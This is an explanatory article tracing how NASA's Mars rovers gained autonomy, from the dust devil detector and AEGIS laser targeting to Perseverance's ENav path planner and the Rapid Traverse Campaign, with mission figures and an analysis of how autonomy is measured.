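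Spirit and Opportunity's engineers had considered letting the rover choose its steering in a basic command, but decided against the extra complexity. According to Maimone and colleagues, wheel wear forced JPL to reconsider. Engineers tested the commands in 25 scenarios over five days in the Mars Yard, and a review board approved them for a software release due in early 2023. JPL was also preparing a version of visual odometry that could process pictures while the rover drove. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* later reported that Curiosity had received an upgrade to help it make driving decisions.

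### Multitasking to save power

Curiosity runs on heat from decaying plutonium, so its power supply shrinks every year. By 2019 JPL's engineers expected power to limit its driving before the wheels did. Engineers had generally sent the rover tasks to do one at a time, and its heaters and instruments used energy throughout. In 2021 they began studying which tasks it could safely combine. JPL's *10 Years Since Landing, NASA's Curiosity Mars Rover Still Has Drive* said the rover was already "doing more multitasking where it's safe to do so". By August 2025 Curiosity had sent data to an orbiter while driving, while moving its arm and while taking pictures, according to JPL's *Marking 13 Years on Mars, NASA's Curiosity Picks Up New Skills* (2025).

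Curiosity can also now go to sleep early. Engineers add spare time to each day's plan in case a task runs long, and the rover used to stay awake through any time left over. Now it sleeps when it finishes its tasks, so it has less recharging to do before the next plan. People still choose the tasks, so a mistake about when to sleep would probably do little harm.

"We were more like cautious parents earlier in the mission," said Reidar Larsen, who led the engineers behind the changes. He attributes them to the team's growing trust in the rover, and years of operation and successful tests must have helped. But the shortage of power gave the engineers a reason to run those tests, and saving even 10 or 20 minutes on a task now mattered. AutoNav had passed its tests in 2013, but on most of Curiosity's drives it would have used time and power to find a path that the planners could already see.

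## Letting the rover choose what to measure, 2006 to 2026

While engineers were working out when to let the rovers steer themselves, scientists began letting them make a few scientific decisions, first about pictures of whirlwinds.

Dust devils cross the Martian plains at unpredictable times. To capture one on camera, Spirit and Opportunity stood still and repeatedly photographed the horizon. As Wagstaff (2008) explains in *Smart Robots on Mars*, the rovers then sent every picture to Earth for a scientist to look through. Many showed no dust devils, but sending them took up radio time that the rovers needed for other data.

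The flight software of 2006 included detectors for dust devils and clouds. *Autonomous Detection of Dust Devils and Clouds on Mars* (Fukunaga, Castano and colleagues, 2006) calls them the first autonomous science processes on the rovers. Wagstaff dates the upload to 2007, which may be when the detectors came into use. JPL's *Onboard Science* (2007) shows a dust devil that the software had found in Opportunity's pictures by April of that year.

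The dust devil detector compares pictures from the same series. If the rover and its camera stay still, the ground looks the same in every picture, so a patch that changes probably shows something moving. But a distant dust devil changes the picture only slightly, and random camera noise changes it too, so a detector that ignores small changes to avoid flagging noise will also miss faint dust devils.

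Over 26 sols, the software found dust devils in 30% of the pictures. According to Wagstaff, sending only those pictures could save up to 70% of the radio time. That figure is the share of pictures in which the software found nothing. Both rovers kept using the detector whenever dust devils were in season.

This was a low-risk place to start. The software sorted pictures the rover had already taken, without moving the rover or switching on an instrument. At worst, a mistake would lose a picture of a dust devil or waste some radio time on a picture without one.

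But sorting could only save radio time. It could not recover what the rover had never recorded, so to do more, the software would have to choose what to measure. In the Pathfinder lander's air pressure readings, for example, scientists found traces of 79 dust devils that had passed over it in 83 sols, but they estimated that continuous recording would have caught between 210 and 349.

### Finding a rock worth a closer look

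A rover often has daylight and power left after a drive, but nobody on Earth has yet seen the rocks in front of it. Scientists used the time for wide panoramas and pictures of the sky, which need no careful aim. Instruments that measure only a small spot had to wait for the next plan. If the rover drove on the first sol of a three-sol plan, they waited until the third was over.

JPL had been working on this problem since the early 2000s in a research project called OASIS. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) describes tests in the Mars Yard in which OASIS software picked out interesting rocks while a planning program checked whether the rover had room for extra observations. The planning program needed more computing power than Opportunity had, so JPL sent only the part that picks targets, called AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science).

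Estlin, Bornstein and colleagues (2014), in *AEGIS Automated Targeting for the MER Opportunity Rover*, describe how it works:

1. The rover photographs the ground with its navigation cameras, in a direction that the team has chosen.
2. An algorithm called Rockster smooths the picture, looks for edges, where the brightness changes sharply, and links them into lines.
3. Rockster cuts the lines where they bend sharply, because a single line may run from a rock onto the horizon. It then joins pieces whose ends lie close together.
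4. It fills in the background, much as a drawing program floods an area with color. Anything the flood cannot reach has a closed outline, and the software treats it as a possible target.
5. AEGIS measures the size, brightness, shape and position of each target.
6. It discards any target outside limits that the scientists have set, such as a minimum size, and any outline that overlaps the rover's own solar panels or antenna.
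7. It ranks the remaining targets against a profile of the features the scientists want.
8. It finds the largest circle that fits inside the top target, takes a stereo pair of pictures to work out the distance to the circle's center, and points the instrument there.

Rockster uses brightness to find outcrop, the exposed top of the bedrock, because outcrop often lies flush with the surrounding soil. Software that looked for changes in height would miss it.

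The shape measurements include a "ruggedness" score, which is the outline's length squared, divided by the area inside it. A circle scores about 12.6, a square scores 16, and a rectangle four times as long as it is wide scores 25, so a high score means a long, narrow shape or a jagged outline. Brightness is less reliable, because a pale rock in shadow can look dark. On Opportunity, AEGIS also measured size without distance data, so a small rock nearby could look as large as a big one farther away.

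For the ranking, AEGIS gave each target a score:

f = α₁x₁ + βα₂x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are two of the measured features. Each α is 1 if the scientists want a high value and −1 if they want a low one. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the second feature counts. Suppose the scientists want large, dark rocks, size and brightness both run from 0 to 1, and brightness counts half as much as size. A rock with a size of 0.8 and a brightness of 0.6 scores 0.8 − 0.3, or 0.5. A smaller but much darker rock, with a size of 0.6 and a brightness of 0.1, scores higher, at 0.55.

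The developers set Rockster to avoid false detections, even though it then overlooked more real rocks. AEGIS needed only one good target per run, so overlooking a rock did little harm, while a false detection wasted the whole observation.

### The first trials on Opportunity

JPL did not have the money or time to build a new version of the flight software around AEGIS, so engineers made it a separate module. The rover loaded the module into memory before each use, which took less than 30 seconds, and cleared it at the next restart. Engineers also cut its memory use from 64 megabytes to 4. Earlier experiments made AEGIS cheaper to try, because it borrowed the command that operators already used for the dust devil detector and aimed the camera with the visual target tracking of 2006.

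The team wrote 348 automated tests of individual functions and ran the whole program on 246 pictures from the two rovers. Three groups reviewed the code, including a group of JPL engineers who did not know the details of AEGIS or the mission's software. On a full-size rover in an indoor sandbox, the team tested AEGIS with bad settings, too little memory and interruptions to confirm that it would either work or stop without harming the rover.

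The team uploaded AEGIS in December 2009, tested its parts one at a time, and first ran the complete system in March 2010, so accounts give either 2009 or 2010 as its start. In the complete run, the scientists asked for large, dark rocks, and all ten of the top-ranked targets matched that description.

Estlin and colleagues list the first 16 runs, which took place over about 14 months. In ten, all or nearly all of the reported targets were rocks, though in two of these an earlier driving error kept the mast from turning to photograph them. Three runs produced no target. Two of these correctly found none because the picture showed mainly soil, and in the third the software reached its time limit. In the other three runs, the software picked wheel tracks, cables on the rover's deck and tiny patches near the horizon, in pictures with no significant rocks. The team changed the settings after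 the mistakes with the cables and the patches. In total, 97 of the 117 targets were rocks.

Sixteen runs in 14 months is light use, and at worst a bad choice wasted some time, power and a few pictures. "It's a way to get some bonus science," Tara Estlin, who led the work, told SpaceNews. On sol 2550 it also saved time, because the rover had already photographed several large boulders that interested the scientists, which left more room for driving in the next plan.

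### From a camera to a laser

Curiosity's ChemCam instrument fires a laser at a rock up to 7 meters away and identifies the elements in it from the light given off by the vaporized rock. Each shot hits a spot about half a millimeter wide, so aim matters far more than it does for a camera.

Before AEGIS, scientists had to aim blind to use ChemCam after a drive. The rover fired its laser at a fixed position, which Wiens's *Welcome & ChemCam Overview* gives as 3 meters away on the rover's right-hand side. "Half the time it would just hit soil," Raymond Francis, who led the engineering of AEGIS for Curiosity, said in JPL's *Laser-targeting A.I. Yields More Mars Science* (2017). Soil measurements were useful, but the scientists preferred rock.

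Estlin, Gaines and colleagues planned to send AEGIS to Curiosity in late summer 2014 (*Automated Targeting for the MSL Rover ChemCam Spectrometer*, 2014). This version could rank targets by any number of features and use stereo pictures to estimate a rock's true size. They also hoped to include TextureCam, a machine learning program that classifies each point in a picture by the pattern of light and dark around it, if the computer had room. AEGIS on Curiosity uses Rockster.

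AEGIS became part of Curiosity's flight software in October 2015, more than a year late. *Automating Science on Mars* (Francis and Estlin, 2018) describes the trials that followed. At first AEGIS only processed pictures and selected targets. The team gave it more authority in steps, and in the last trials it chose a target, pointed ChemCam and fired the laser. The trials ended in February 2016. They took months partly because the team examined the results after each round and partly because the scientists had already planned a study of sand dunes for January. Routine use began in May 2016, after training for the scientists and operators.

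A typical run took place on July 14 that year, sol 1400. Curiosity drove 13 meters and photographed its surroundings a few minutes later. The scientists had asked for bright outcrop because the darker rocks in the area tended to be loose. According to JPL's *Autonomous Selection of a Rover's Laser Target on Mars*, ChemCam hit a grid of nine points on the chosen rock within half an hour of the photograph.

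AEGIS also corrects the aim of shots that people have planned. The mast that carries ChemCam can be off by about 2 milliradians because of play in its motors, changes in temperature and the rover settling on the ground. That error shifts the aim by 2 millimeters for every meter of distance, so at 5 meters the laser lands 1 centimeter off, enough to miss a mineral vein 5 millimeters wide.

With the correction switched on, ChemCam first photographs the planned target through its telescope. AEGIS outlines the vein and moves the aim to its center before the laser fires. Francis, Estlin and colleagues report in *AEGIS Intelligent Targeting Deployed for the Curiosity Rover's ChemCam Instrument* that this adds 90 to 100 seconds. Without it, a miss could delay the measurement by a sol or more while people studied the pictures and sent a new aim. Francis and Estlin report that the correction had improved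 the aim every time up to March 2018.

Curiosity's team used AEGIS 54 times in the first year, but only twice to correct the aim at a rock that people had chosen, even though this required less trust than letting the software choose the rock. This was probably because few targets were thin enough to need the correction, whereas almost every drive ended with time that the scientists could not otherwise use well. The team's use of each function seems to have depended more on how useful it was than on how much authority it gave the software.

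### How good the choices were

Over 2.5 kilometers of ground new to the rover, AEGIS picked the material the scientists most wanted more than 93% of the time. The team expected blind aiming to do so about 24% of the time. In that test the preferred material was outcrop, which records how and where the rock formed. JPL has also published figures for the software's first four years on Curiosity:

| Share of targets | AEGIS | Blind aiming |
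|---|---|---|
| Preferred material, first year | over 93% | about 24% |
| Preferred material, first four years | over 86% | under 20% |
| Outcrop or other rock, first four years | over 90% | under 40% |

The 24% is the rate expected "without intelligent targeting", according to the abstract of the 2017 paper on the first year, which Yirka (2017) reprints in *Software on Mars rover allows it to pick research targets autonomously*. It does not come from a trial in which Curiosity fired blind at the same stops. A blind shot always went to the same position beside the rover, so its chance of hitting outcrop depended on how much of the ground was outcrop. The 24% therefore probably means that outcrop covered about a quarter of the ground. That would fit Francis's estimate that half the blind shots hit soil, if most of the rest hit loose rocks.

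Blind aiming is easy to beat because it involves no choice. *AI for Science in Space* points out that a fair comparison with human targeting would give people the same pictures and the same time to decide. JPL's figures include no such comparison, so they do not show whether AEGIS chooses as well as a geologist. They do show that AEGIS beats what the rover could otherwise do in the hours after a drive, when no geologist could have chosen a target. The 93% figure measures only how often the software found the kind of rock it had been told to find. A geologist might have passed over some of those rocks for others in the same picture.

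JPL reports that ChemCam's average rose from 255 laser shots per sol to 311 after AEGIS arrived. It calls this a 25% increase, but the figures work out to 22%. Yirka gives a rise from 256 to 327, or 28%. Both are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes in how the team used the rover could account for part of the rise.

By March 2018, AEGIS had chosen more than 130 targets on Curiosity, about six a month. The team kept using it at a slightly slower pace, and by May 11, 2026, the total was 596. On Perseverance, AEGIS had chosen 293 targets by the same date.

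Some of the rocks AEGIS chose had unusual chemistry. A target on sol 1612 had the highest chlorine level ChemCam had ever measured, and one on sol 1662 was rich in phosphorus, manganese and iron. Scientists followed up on both. AEGIS selected rocks only by their appearance, so it could not have picked these for their chemistry. It helped by aiming the laser at more rocks, which gave scientists more chances to find something unexpected.

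### Keeping the laser off the rover and the telescope off the Sun

A mistake with a laser can do more damage than a mistake with a camera. SuperCam, ChemCam's successor on Perseverance, typically fires its laser 300 times at each target, and the laser leaves small pits in the titanium plate that scientists use to calibrate the instrument. Pointing the telescope too close to the Sun can also damage it.

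AEGIS therefore checks each possible target before choosing it. Francis, Estlin and colleagues (2024), in *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument on the Mars 2020 Perseverance*, describe three checks:

- **Sun.** It calculates where the Sun is and rejects targets that would point the telescope too close to it.
- **Collision.** It uses the current positions of the suspension and the arm to work out whether the beam would hit any part of the rover.
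- **Range.** It rejects targets that are too near or too far for the laser, and any whose distance it could not measure well.

The range check mainly prevents wasted measurements, while the other two checks protect the hardware. The flight software also protects the hardware by refusing any command, from AEGIS or from people, that would point the telescope unsafely at the Sun or fire the laser at the rover. A refusal would lose some or all of the measurement, so the designers wanted AEGIS to avoid dangerous targets itself. According to JPL, no AEGIS run on Perseverance has triggered the flight software's protections.

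The checks are valid only while the wheels and arm stay where they were. The arm could move into the path of the beam after AEGIS chooses a target, for example, so the software cancels the shot if either has moved.

Perseverance landed in February 2021, and its team began testing AEGIS in March 2022, though Francis and Estlin had expected in 2018 that the rover would have the software from the start of its work on Mars. The mission reviewed the first runs in detail and again proceeded in stages, even though AEGIS had been in routine use on Curiosity for almost six years. The team started with a basic version, which NASA says was nicknamed AEGIS-Lite. It ran on sol 442, May 18, 2022, and the operations team first used it themselves a week later. In February 2023 a fuller version let the team adjust the settings for each run. It could also choose targets from pictures the rover had taken earlier,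 and keep them in memory while the rover slept.

The software still makes poor choices. Perseverance's usual profile favors pale outcrop, and where there are only a few small, dark rocks, AEGIS sometimes outlines pale soil between them and picks that as its target. Scientists can use the result, since they sometimes measure soil anyway. In one case, the rover steered itself to the end of a drive and stopped on a slope, tilted so that the Sun was in the picture. AEGIS found few targets and rejected them all. For the rest of that drive campaign, the team pointed the camera away from the west and kept using the software.

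### Did scientists give up choices?

On Curiosity, scientists mostly gained time from AEGIS. Francis and Estlin write that without the software, the rover would never have measured the targets it chose, because nobody on Earth could aim at them before the next plan. Francis told JPL that the software used "time that otherwise wasn't available". *Space AI* (2025) likewise describes AEGIS as extending the science plan within limits people set, not replacing geologists.

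An AEGIS run takes several minutes of computing, followed by the measurement itself, and both use power. Perseverance's team leaves AEGIS out when energy is very short or when other work after a drive needs the same time.

AEGIS also changed what scientists chose to measure. ChemCam results from its targets sometimes reached Earth in time for the next plan, and Curiosity's team often followed up when the chemistry was interesting. If a site had three types of rock and AEGIS had already measured one, the team could concentrate on the other two. Roger Wiens, then head of the SuperCam team, noted in *Pew pew! Perseverance rover on Mars picks its own prize rocks* that the team can learn of an unusual rock from early results before the rover drives away. Early results can also give the team a reason to leave. Once, SuperCam data from a rock that AEGIS had chosen showed that the local rocks lacked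 the chemistry the team was looking for, and the rover moved on without drilling a sample.

Over 83 sols in 2024, Perseverance drove 2.44 kilometers from Bunsen Peak to Bright Angel. The team included AEGIS in 45 of its 48 plans for this period. SuperCam's laser measured 112 targets, of which AEGIS chose half and people chose the rest. In 12 of the plans, AEGIS chose every target.

Francis and colleagues explain that driving took up so much of each plan that the team sometimes cut measurements of targets it would have chosen itself before a drive. By their account, long drives left scientists fewer chances to choose targets, and AEGIS made up part of the loss. But a team that can count on a measurement after each drive may also find it easier to skip one beforehand. Francis and colleagues do not compare the number of targets people chose during the rapid drive to the delta in spring 2022,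 before AEGIS was in regular use, with the number they chose later. That comparison would help separate the two effects.

Scientists also decide less often what kind of rock the rover should look for. They can change the profile in every plan, but Francis and colleagues found that one profile suits many kinds of terrain and can stay in use for long periods. Over hundreds of targets, a standing preference for pale outcrop will affect which of the crater's rocks the rover measures, and scientists who study how those rocks vary need to allow for that. Scientists still decide which results to follow up, and that is the more important choice.

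### Choosing by chemistry

AEGIS selects rocks by their appearance, while PIXL, an instrument on Perseverance's arm, adjusts its measurements according to what the rock contains. PIXL directs a narrow X-ray beam at the rock, point by point, and identifies elements from the X-rays that come back.

PIXL measures each point by counting X-rays. The random error in a count shrinks with the square root of the counting time, so halving the error takes four times as long. Counting for longer at every point would make a scan very slow. With adaptive sampling, PIXL analyzes each reading during the scan and counts for longer only at points that meet a rule.

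Scientists can write the rule in two ways, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). One uses a ternary diagram, a triangle that shows the proportions of three ingredients. If a point contains amounts A, B and C of them, its place in the triangle depends on three shares:

a = A / (A + B + C), b = B / (A + B + C), c = C / (A + B + C)

The shares always add up to 1, and each corner of the triangle stands for a pure ingredient. Minerals with different proportions fall in different parts of the triangle, so scientists can mark the region that interests them, and PIXL stays longer at any point that falls inside it. If they want points where the first ingredient's share is more than half, PIXL stays longer at a reading of 12, 5 and 3, where that share is 0.6. It spends no extra time on a reading of 8, 7 and 5, where the share is 0.4. The other kind of rule comes from machine learning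 and sets a threshold that a reading has to pass.

PIXL's developers describe adaptive sampling as the first autonomous decision-making on another planet based on analyzing composition in real time. The arm is already in place when the software makes its choice, so a wrong choice wastes some measuring time but poses little risk to the rover. The method gives better data only where the rule applies. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* cautions that longer measurements at the chosen points do not test the places the software did not choose. If the rule leaves out an unexpected mineral, scientists can notice it only from the short reading.

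## Perseverance: autonomous driving becomes the normal mode, 2021 to 2026

Curiosity's planners mostly left AutoNav off because it was slow, and JPL designed the next rover to remove that delay. Perseverance landed in Jezero Crater on February 18, 2021, with the same top speed as Curiosity, 4.2 centimeters a second. Engineers had chosen its gears for climbing power, which limited its speed. Perseverance drives at nearly the same speed in autonomous and directed modes. Rankin and colleagues call it the first NASA Mars rover whose autonomous speed is limited by its wheel motors instead of by sensing or computing.

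### Planning while the wheels turn

Perseverance's second computer, the Vision Compute Element, has a configurable image-processing chip, which JPL set up to match points between the left and right images and to help with visual odometry. The matching now takes milliseconds, so the rover can plan its next move while still making the current one. At top speed, it has about 24 seconds to plan each meter.

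JPL also replaced GESTALT, the program that had rated terrain on the three earlier rovers, with a path planner called ENav, short for Enhanced Navigation. Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation*, describe one planning cycle, with the settings they used in simulation:

1. The mast cameras take a pair of pictures as the rover drives, and the vision computer turns them into a cloud of points with known positions.
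2. ENav adds the points to a height map centered on the rover. Each square of the map holds the average height of the points inside it.
3. It updates a second map, coarser but wider, that gives each square a cost based on its tilt, its roughness and the time needed to cross it. Ground that is far too steep, or that people have marked as off limits, gets an infinite cost. Ground the rover has not yet photographed costs more than flat ground, but the rover may still enter it.
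4. It lists the possible paths. Each begins with one of 14 turns on the spot (one of which is no turn at all), followed by a 3-meter arc with one of 11 curvatures and then a second such arc. That makes 14 × 11 × 11, or 1,694 paths, reaching about 6 meters ahead.
5. It ranks the paths by the time they take, the cost of the squares they cross and the estimated cost of getting from the end of the path to the goal.
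6. It checks the paths for safety, starting with the cheapest. After finding a safe one it checks a limited number of others, then picks the cheapest that passed.
7. The rover drives only the first meter of the chosen arc, or the first 30 degrees of a turn, and the cycle starts again.

The safety check in step 6, called Approximate Clearance Evaluation or ACE, differs from GESTALT mainly in that it checks each wheel separately, whereas GESTALT treated the whole rover as a disc. Nobody can predict exactly where a slipping wheel will end up, so the software draws a box around all the places it might be. ACE finds the highest and lowest ground in each box and calculates the worst tilt, the worst suspension angles and the smallest gap under the rover's belly that those heights allow. The path fails the check if any of these values breaks a limit.

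Suppose a rover's belly rides 60 centimeters above the ground under its wheels, and a 30-centimeter rock stands between them. The 30-centimeter gap would meet the 25-centimeter limit that Perseverance used until 2024. If every wheel's box contains a dip 10 centimeters deep, the worst-case gap is 20 centimeters, so ACE would reject the path even though the wheels might miss the dips.

Calculating exactly how a rover settles on rough ground requires many rounds of approximation, which would take a spacecraft processor too long. *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (Otsu and Ghosh, 2018) presents ACE, which avoids those rounds by calculating limits that always err on the side of caution. This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the height map.

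Even ACE takes 10 to 20 milliseconds per position. Checking every path at 25-centimeter intervals would require 12 checks on each of 154 first arcs and 1,694 second arcs, for a total of 22,176 checks and at least 3.7 minutes. ENav usually avoids this by ranking the paths first. But when the best-ranked paths are all unsafe, the rover may finish driving its current meter before ENav has chosen the next path, and it has to stop and wait. Engineers call this "overthinking".

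In simulations on easy ground, with few rocks and slopes of 15 degrees or less, ENav reached a goal 80 meters away in every trial. On harder ground it succeeded in about 70% of trials, took paths about 25% longer than a straight line and took too long in a fifth of its planning cycles. A trial could fail because the software ran out of time or found no path, or because the rover broke a safety limit. *MLNav* (Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2022) described ENav as still far behind human drivers on complex ground, where it often missed paths that existed.

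Both papers propose a neural network, trained on the results of earlier ACE checks, to predict which paths will pass. ACE would still check the chosen path, so a bad prediction would waste time without making the drive less safe. In simulations of difficult terrain, the network cut the average number of checks per cycle from 377 to 283, but raised the success rate only from 69.9% to 72.5%.

### The first year of driving

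Engineers tested AutoNav in the Mars Yard by placing rocks in front of OPTIMISM, Perseverance's full-size twin. Tyler Del Sesto, who led the testing and later became one of Perseverance's drivers, told JPL that the obstacles sometimes seemed a little overboard.

During Perseverance's first 98 sols on Mars, the team checked out the rover and its helicopter and drove cautiously. On sol 47 the rover covered 40 meters without using its cameras to measure its motion or map the ground, the longest such drive in the mission's first three and a half years. On sol 123 it drove 74 meters along a path people had chosen, using visual odometry. ENav steered for about half of the first 2.2 kilometers, according to Daftry and colleagues. Drivers often took the rover through difficult ground themselves and then let ENav continue beyond the terrain they could see, much as Spirit's planners had done.

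Drives grew longer once the rover was on open ground. On February 15, 2022, it covered 319.8 meters in one sol, about 100 meters more than the record Opportunity had set in 2005. By then the team was preparing to drive to the river delta as fast as possible.

### The Rapid Traverse Campaign

The delta was 2.4 kilometers away in a straight line, but the direct route crossed Séítah, an area of sand ripples and rocky outcrops. Planners also considered a 4.8-kilometer route around the north side. They expected AutoNav to drive 200 to 250 meters a sol on the long route, but fewer than 50 meters on many sols of the short one. At those rates, the long route would take 19 to 24 driving sols and the short one could take 48 or more. They chose the long route, partly because AutoNav had already driven successfully on that kind of ground.

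Making time for driving took months of negotiation as well as engineering. A working group from all the operations teams met weekly and borrowed ideas from a similar push on Curiosity in 2014. The project agreed early with its science leaders to cut back observations and not to plan any use of the arm. Anyone who wanted an exception had to ask days ahead, and managers judged each request by how much driving the whole campaign would lose. They allowed one detour, so that a ground-penetrating radar could scan the edge of Séítah. Engineers shortened the planning day, canceled some midday radio sessions so that the rover could keep moving, and wrote software that let it take a new bearing from the Sun during a long drive. Three to four weeks before the campaign began, they ran a short "flight school" on the new procedures and briefed the operations staff on the new ways of driving.

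The campaign ran from sol 379 to sol 409, between March 14 and April 14, 2022. On a typical sol with fresh pictures, people directed up to the first 30 meters and set waypoints no more than about 120 meters apart for the rest. AutoNav found its own way between them. Rankin and colleagues' log accounts for the 31 sols as follows:

| What happened | Sols |
|---|---|
| The rover drove until its allotted time ran out | 22 |
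| AutoNav found no safe path and stopped early (sol 385) | 1 |
| The flight software reset in mid-drive (sol 390) | 1 |
| The team planned a drive that never ran (sols 381, 391 and 392) | 3 |
| The team recovered from the reset and took new pictures (sols 393 and 394) | 2 |
| Data from Mars arrived too late for planning (sols 403 and 406) | 2 |

The team planned 27 drives, and the rover carried out 24. It drove 5,063.4 meters, more than it had in its first 13 months, and AutoNav steered for 4,802 of them, or 94.8%. Planners had forecast 22 drives averaging 218 meters of progress along the route, but the rover needed 24, averaging 201 meters.

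Most of the lost time came from problems unrelated to steering. The commands for the sol 381 drive never reached Mars because a program on Earth could not handle the size of the simulation results. A previously unknown bug caused the reset on sol 390, and the campaign lost four more sols. Images also accumulated in the rover's memory because AutoNav took about one pair per meter, even though the scientists were taking fewer. The team had to save fewer images and compress some of its data more heavily.

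At the end of the campaign, the planners tried a new way to keep the rover driving when the timing of radio passes left them without the previous sol's results during their working day. Normally they would have skipped a sol. For sols 408 and 409, they instead sent the rover the drive it already had, with extra waypoints added at the end. The rover kept a record of which leg it was on, so it could resume wherever it had stopped. It drove 699.9 meters over sols 407 to 409, although the planners did not know exactly where it would start on the last two sols.

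### What people still marked by hand

AutoNav still could not recognize deep sand, so rover planners used orbital images to draw keep-out zones around possible sand traps and keep-in zones around ground they considered safe. They also drew keep-out zones around other things the rover had to avoid, such as sample tubes, the helicopter or a rock the scientists wanted to keep intact.

The rover needs an accurate estimate of its position to stay out of a keep-out zone. That estimate gets less certain as it drives, so the software enlarges the zones. On sol 385 the route led between two small craters, and planners had marked both rims as keep-out zones. After the rover had driven 470 meters without a position correction from Earth, the enlarged zones met in the middle. An uncertainty of 10 meters, for example, is enough to close a gap 20 meters wide. AutoNav stopped, as the planners had expected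 it might, and the next day they used new pictures to correct the rover's position. The rover could not yet correct its own position by matching its surroundings to orbital maps.

During the campaign, the team also let the rover steer itself around and through small sand ripples for the first time. AutoNav went around some ripples because the cameras could not measure them well, and drove over others with little slip.

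Marking up a route had become much quicker since Spirit's time, when planners wrote hundreds of commands by hand. Townsend and Maimone's *Remotely Controlled Mobility* describes a drawing program, MobSketch, that turns a planner's sketch of a drive into commands in less than a second. This made directed drives easier to prepare too, but planners still could not see the ground beyond the next rise.

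### Boulders, buried rocks and steep slopes

In June 2023 Perseverance reached Snowdrift Peak, a boulder field about half a kilometer wide. Going around would have taken weeks, so the team sent the rover through it. The straight-line route, with two stops at boulders that interested the scientists, was 520 meters. The rover drove 759 meters, and much of the extra distance came from AutoNav steering around rocks too small to show in orbital pictures. Excluding sols spent on science, the crossing took six autonomous drives. Del Sesto, an experienced driver, estimated that Curiosity would probably have needed 12 more sols, though no other rover has crossed the field for comparison. Del Sesto also stopped thinking that the Mars Yard obstacles had been excessive.

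A few months later, on sols 896 and 897, the rover's wheels jammed against mostly buried rocks while steering for a turn on the spot. Neither people nor software could have seen this hazard. Similar jams later made some brakes close before their motors had slowed enough, which can damage both. The mission allows each motor five such events in its lifetime, and one motor had three in 156 sols. Verma, Maimone and colleagues report in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* that the team halted driving after sol 1052, changed nine motor settings and resumed on sol 1066.

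AutoNav's first long failure began on sol 1096, in March 2024. The rover was crossing rough ground on its way to a river valley, and several drives ended because the software could not find a path. For two months, people planned every drive themselves, and only as far as they could safely see. These 35 drives averaged 43 meters, compared with 130 meters for the mission's AutoNav drives.

The project set up a group that included AutoNav's original developers to improve the system. The group found that several limits were stricter than necessary. It cut the required gap under the rover's belly from 25 to 20 centimeters and raised the steepest tilt AutoNav could plan for from 16 to 20 degrees. The developers had chosen 16 when the rover was driving on mostly flat ground. The group also proposed nine changes to the flight software, which the mission approved for a release due after June 2025.

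In August 2024 the rover began climbing toward the crater's rim, and its first two uphill drives stopped early, mainly because of the slope. The team ran thousands of simulated drives, found no loss of safety, and raised the planning limit to 24 degrees on sol 1246. It did not change a separate 25-degree limit on the rover's actual tilt. The rover checks its tilt eight times a second and stops if it exceeds that limit.

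After that, AutoNav no longer failed to find paths, but the rover slipped. Four of the five drives between sols 1251 and 1264 ended early because of slip. Engineers prepared several tables of expected slip so that planners could load the one that matched the local ground. They also allowed AutoNav to continue at up to 80% slip instead of 60%. On sol 1296, in October 2024, the rover used AutoNav at a tilt of more than 20 degrees for the first time, according to Townsend and Maimone. They add that the team still makes short, careful test drives before crossing an unfamiliar kind of surface.

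### What "90% autonomous" counts

JPL has reported for several years that Perseverance does about 90% of its driving autonomously. Verma and colleagues' figures up to sol 1265, in September 2024, allow a closer look:

| Driving mode | Distance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoNav maps the ground and steers around hazards | 22,332 m | 75.1% |
| People choose the path, and software maps the ground without acting on the map | 4,554 m | 15.3% |
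| People choose the path, and the rover stops if its map shows a hazard | 180 m | 0.6% |
| People choose the path, and software does not map the ground | 2,721 m | 9.1% |

Verma and colleagues count the first three modes as autonomous, which gives 91%, but software did no steering in the second. The rover chose its own path for three quarters of the distance, still far more than on any earlier NASA rover. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* reports a figure of 88% for the first 17.7 kilometers. That figure may also include driving that software did not steer, since the abstract describes it as the distance AutoNav "evaluated".

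On June 19, 2025, Perseverance drove 411.7 meters in 4 hours and 24 minutes, the longest drive in a single sol, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). Its total distance passed the length of a marathon in June 2026, after five years and four months. Opportunity took 11 years and two months to drive that far, according to JPL's *NASA's HiRISE Captures Perseverance Marking a Milestone on Mars* (2026).

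On October 11, 2026, a 91-meter drive took Perseverance's total to 45.22 kilometers, past Opportunity's 45.16, and made it the farthest-driven vehicle on another world. collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) reports that AutoNav accounted for more than 90% of Perseverance's driving, compared with about 5% for Spirit and Opportunity. Perseverance's power source was also an advantage. Gough (2026), in *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*, points out that comparing a plutonium-powered rover with a solar-powered one is unfair.

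Mark Maimone, now deputy chief of the team that drives Perseverance, said that the newest software gets the rover "to steer less and roll more". That should also reduce wear on the steering motors. Camera glare is now one of the main limits on a drive, forcing the rover to park by mid-afternoon when it is heading toward the Sun.

The percentage of distance driven autonomously is a poor measure of autonomy by itself. China's Zhurong rover landed three months after Perseverance, and its team also directed the first part of each drive and let the rover avoid obstacles for the rest. Rankin and colleagues report that autonomous driving covered more than 40% of roughly the first kilometer, a far higher share than on Curiosity. But Zhurong's longest autonomous drive in a sol was about 15 meters, while Perseverance's drivers were letting their rover drive itself for hundreds of meters at a time,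 much of it over ground that no rover camera had photographed.

### Speed or trust?

ENav, which was new to Mars, steered for about half of Perseverance's first 2.2 kilometers in 2021. Curiosity's team had used AutoNav for less than a tenth of its driving, although that version had driven on three rovers since 2004 without a known collision. JPL ran both rovers, and some of the same people drove them, so if trust had been the main limit, AutoNav's longer record should have led to more use on Curiosity. ENav's greater speed explains the gap better, though Curiosity's worn wheels and short, science-led drives also contributed.

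Verma and colleagues write that the team "often chooses to drive autonomously" because it is about as fast as the alternatives. Up to sol 1265, AutoNav averaged 92 meters an hour, and drives without hazard checks averaged 83, though the 83 figure includes 15 hours that the paper's breakdown by mode leaves out. When people chose the path and visual odometry was running, the rover averaged 99 to 100. AutoNav was therefore between 11% faster and 8% slower than the alternatives. For Spirit's planners, the gap in speed between modes had been more than three to one.

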